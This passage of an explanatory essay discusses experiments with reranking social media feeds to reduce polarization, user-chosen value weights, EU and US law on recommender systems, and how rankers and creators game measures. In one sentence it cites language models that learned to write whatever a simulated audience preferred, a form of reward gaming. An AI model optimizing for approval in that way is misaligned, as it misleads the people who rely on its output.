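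Meta's 2020 trials had a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed an effect that small. The new result isn't very secure either, because the researchers specified ten main outcomes in advance, and testing that many at the 5% level produces half a false positive on average if the rankers have no effect. But all five rankers' estimates pointed toward less polarization, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect with a different method.

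People with the new rankers spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could serve society better without losing engagement, since X's own ranker evidently didn't maximize time there. That seems right for time spent, although one ranker, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. Most of this decline came from Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both put unfamiliar accounts in people's feeds, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts that people may have valued. The ranker that moved toxic posts down reduced polarization about as much as Add News and had no significant effect on this index, so on these results it offers a better compromise.

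The trial found no effect on well-being, empathy toward opponents, support for political violence or beliefs about how many others support it. News knowledge didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

Bridging-based ranking needs real approval from both sides, so none of this is a strict test of it. Uprank Bridging scored posts only on their text. Diverse Approval came closest, but it used a language model's guess about what average Republicans and Democrats would approve of, and it didn't significantly reduce polarization. The clearest lesson is that moving constructive posts up did more when the ranker also moved hostile posts down, although the difference between the ranker that did both and the one that only moved posts up wasn't significant.

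### Would a whole platform see a larger effect?

Stray and colleagues expect that polarization would fall further if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. Their simplest reason is that the extension worked only in desktop browsers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, so participants kept seeing ordinary feeds for much of the day. A ranker that worked on both would give people more exposure to the reranked feed, and Piccardi and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of exposure matters.

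They also expect people to influence one another. In related experiments they cite, less polarized users shared less polarizing content, so their friends' feeds would improve too. This would add to the effect, but the addition would start small because each person changes by only 0.03 standard deviations.

The effect on creators could matter more. Like the earlier ranking trials, this one was too small to affect what they post, so it can't show how they would respond to a change for everyone. The European parties became harsher after Facebook's 2018 change, so creators might become calmer if a platform rewarded different posts. But they could also imitate the qualities that the software rewards, for example by using a moving personal story to make people hate a minority.

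The platforms' own rankers also kept running during the experiment. The extension reordered, replaced or added to the top 30 to 50 posts that each platform had chosen, so most posts still came from engagement ranking, and the platforms continued to learn from what participants did. A company that built bridging into every stage could find better candidate posts than an extension can, but it could also weaken the bridging whenever engagement fell.

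Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough to capture a lasting effect, since users usually adjust to a ranking change in about three months. Their argument covers adjustment by viewers but not by creators or society. Together, their reasons make a larger effect more likely than not, but they don't support any particular estimate of its size.

### Letting users set the objective

In both trials, researchers decided which posts were hostile or constructive. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left that decision to users in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They reranked people's X feeds by the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used to audit the platform. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and the ranker combines these labels with weights for how strongly the user wants each value to appear, so a user can ask for more caring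 and less dominance.

In one experiment with 141 people, the ranker's weights came from a questionnaire about personal values. In another, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched their feeds change. Participants then saw their original feed and the reranked version without labels. They could tell which was which, although this became harder when the ranker combined more values.

The new feeds ordered posts very differently from the old ones. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's τ between the two orders was 0.06, on a scale from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. A given pair of posts therefore kept its order only about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The original feeds had evidently not been ranking by these values. However, a feed that people recognise as their own is not necessarily calmer or more accurate.

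People often chose weights that matched their personal values, so a feed built this way may mostly agree with them. Milli and colleagues found the same problem when they ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, which reduced anger but left fewer posts from political opponents. Labelling posts by the values they express also doesn't exclude hostility. A user who asks for more posts about caring might get many that call the other party heartless.

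People may choose differently when they build a feed for someone else than when they choose for themselves. Kim and colleagues asked 20 young adults to build a news feed for an invented person. The participants considered diversity and trustworthiness as well as the person's interests, and they found the results more satisfying than a feed built to maximize engagement. With so few participants and an imaginary reader, this is only weak evidence that a platform could get broader feeds by asking what a good feed should contain instead of what the user wants next.

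Few people use ranking controls other than following accounts. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, most platforms said that only a few percent of their users did. Changing the default has a much larger effect than offering a control. When Meta let people opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Putting a control on every post can also increase its use, by as much as tenfold on one platform.

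A control that few people use can still help others if a model learns from it. Meta did this with Facebook's "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, which sometimes revealed that people wanted fewer posts like one they had just liked. In another Facebook analysis from 2022, a model that predicted which posts people would dismiss reduced what the company called viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Used this way, the control becomes another ranking signal, based for most users on a prediction of what they would have pressed.

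### What the law can require

A company can ignore all of this unless the law requires it to act. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services, including their recommender systems, create systemic risks, such as risks to elections, civic discourse and mental well-being. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the ranker, and undergo an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

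These duties affect the objective only indirectly, because the company does the first assessment and proposes the remedy. The Act gives users a more definite right to at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling them. That version doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's shows videos popular locally and worldwide, so a platform could comply while still rewarding whatever gets a reaction. Such a feed would stop a user's own arguments from bringing them more arguments, but it wouldn't change what creators gain from provoking people.

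Making the profiled feed the default also limits this right. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to that feed, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve users' choices.

In the United States, the First Amendment limits how lawmakers can regulate feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform's decisions about which posts to include and how to arrange them can be protected expression, but it did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A pure engagement ranker might be such a feed, although X's engineers choose the weights by hand, which looks more like an editorial decision. A law that required platforms to favour bridging posts would probably face a harder challenge than one that restricted the use of behavioural data.

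In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict personalized feeds for children unless a parent consents. In September 2025, a federal appeals court largely refused to block California's law. These laws protect children but leave adult feeds unchanged, along with most of what creators gain from them.

American courts have also disagreed about whether people can sue over recommendations. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. One federal appeals court held in 2024 that the law didn't cover TikTok's recommendations, which it treated as the company's own speech, but another held in 2025 that it did cover Facebook's ranking. Later decisions may have changed this. Liability would give companies a reason to avoid the worst harms, but a gradual rise in hostility rarely has an identifiable victim who could sue.

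### Keeping one measure outside the loop

When a feed rewards a signal, people have a reason to produce more of it. Users already report and block accounts strategically to push down content they oppose, and some platforms respond by limiting how much these actions count. Bridging gives organised groups a reason to pose as supporters of the other side. Software that scores compassion or reasoning is particularly easy to game because people can use a language model to try hundreds of wordings until one scores well, much as El and Zou's models learned to write what a simulated audience preferred.

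A platform can detect drift toward outrage only with a measure that its ranker isn't optimized for and its creators aren't trying to raise. Meta's 5.4% rise in high survey ratings doesn't qualify, because the ranker was trained on answers to the same question. Meta could ask a separate random sample a different question, such as how they felt about the past week's feed, and never use the answers for training. It could also leave some users on an older ranker for years, as Facebook did when it discovered that weaker quality rules eventually reduced activity.

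Such measures are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes affect people's overall satisfaction too little to detect, so only the largest platforms can hope to measure the effect. Outsiders can help by using browser extensions like those in the two field trials, but these don't cover phone use. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some platform data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including failing to give researchers adequate access to data.

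Keeping the survey answers out of the training data isn't quite enough. Suppose a company tests 100 new rankers that make no real difference, then launches the one with the best survey result. Chance alone will make the winner look about 2.5 standard errors better than average. If the company repeats this for years, it will also select rankers that raise the score without improving the feed, as happened in Krueger and colleagues' simulations when selection between models rewarded behavior that training did not. The company would have to retest each winner on new people and replace the survey question after using it for enough decisions.
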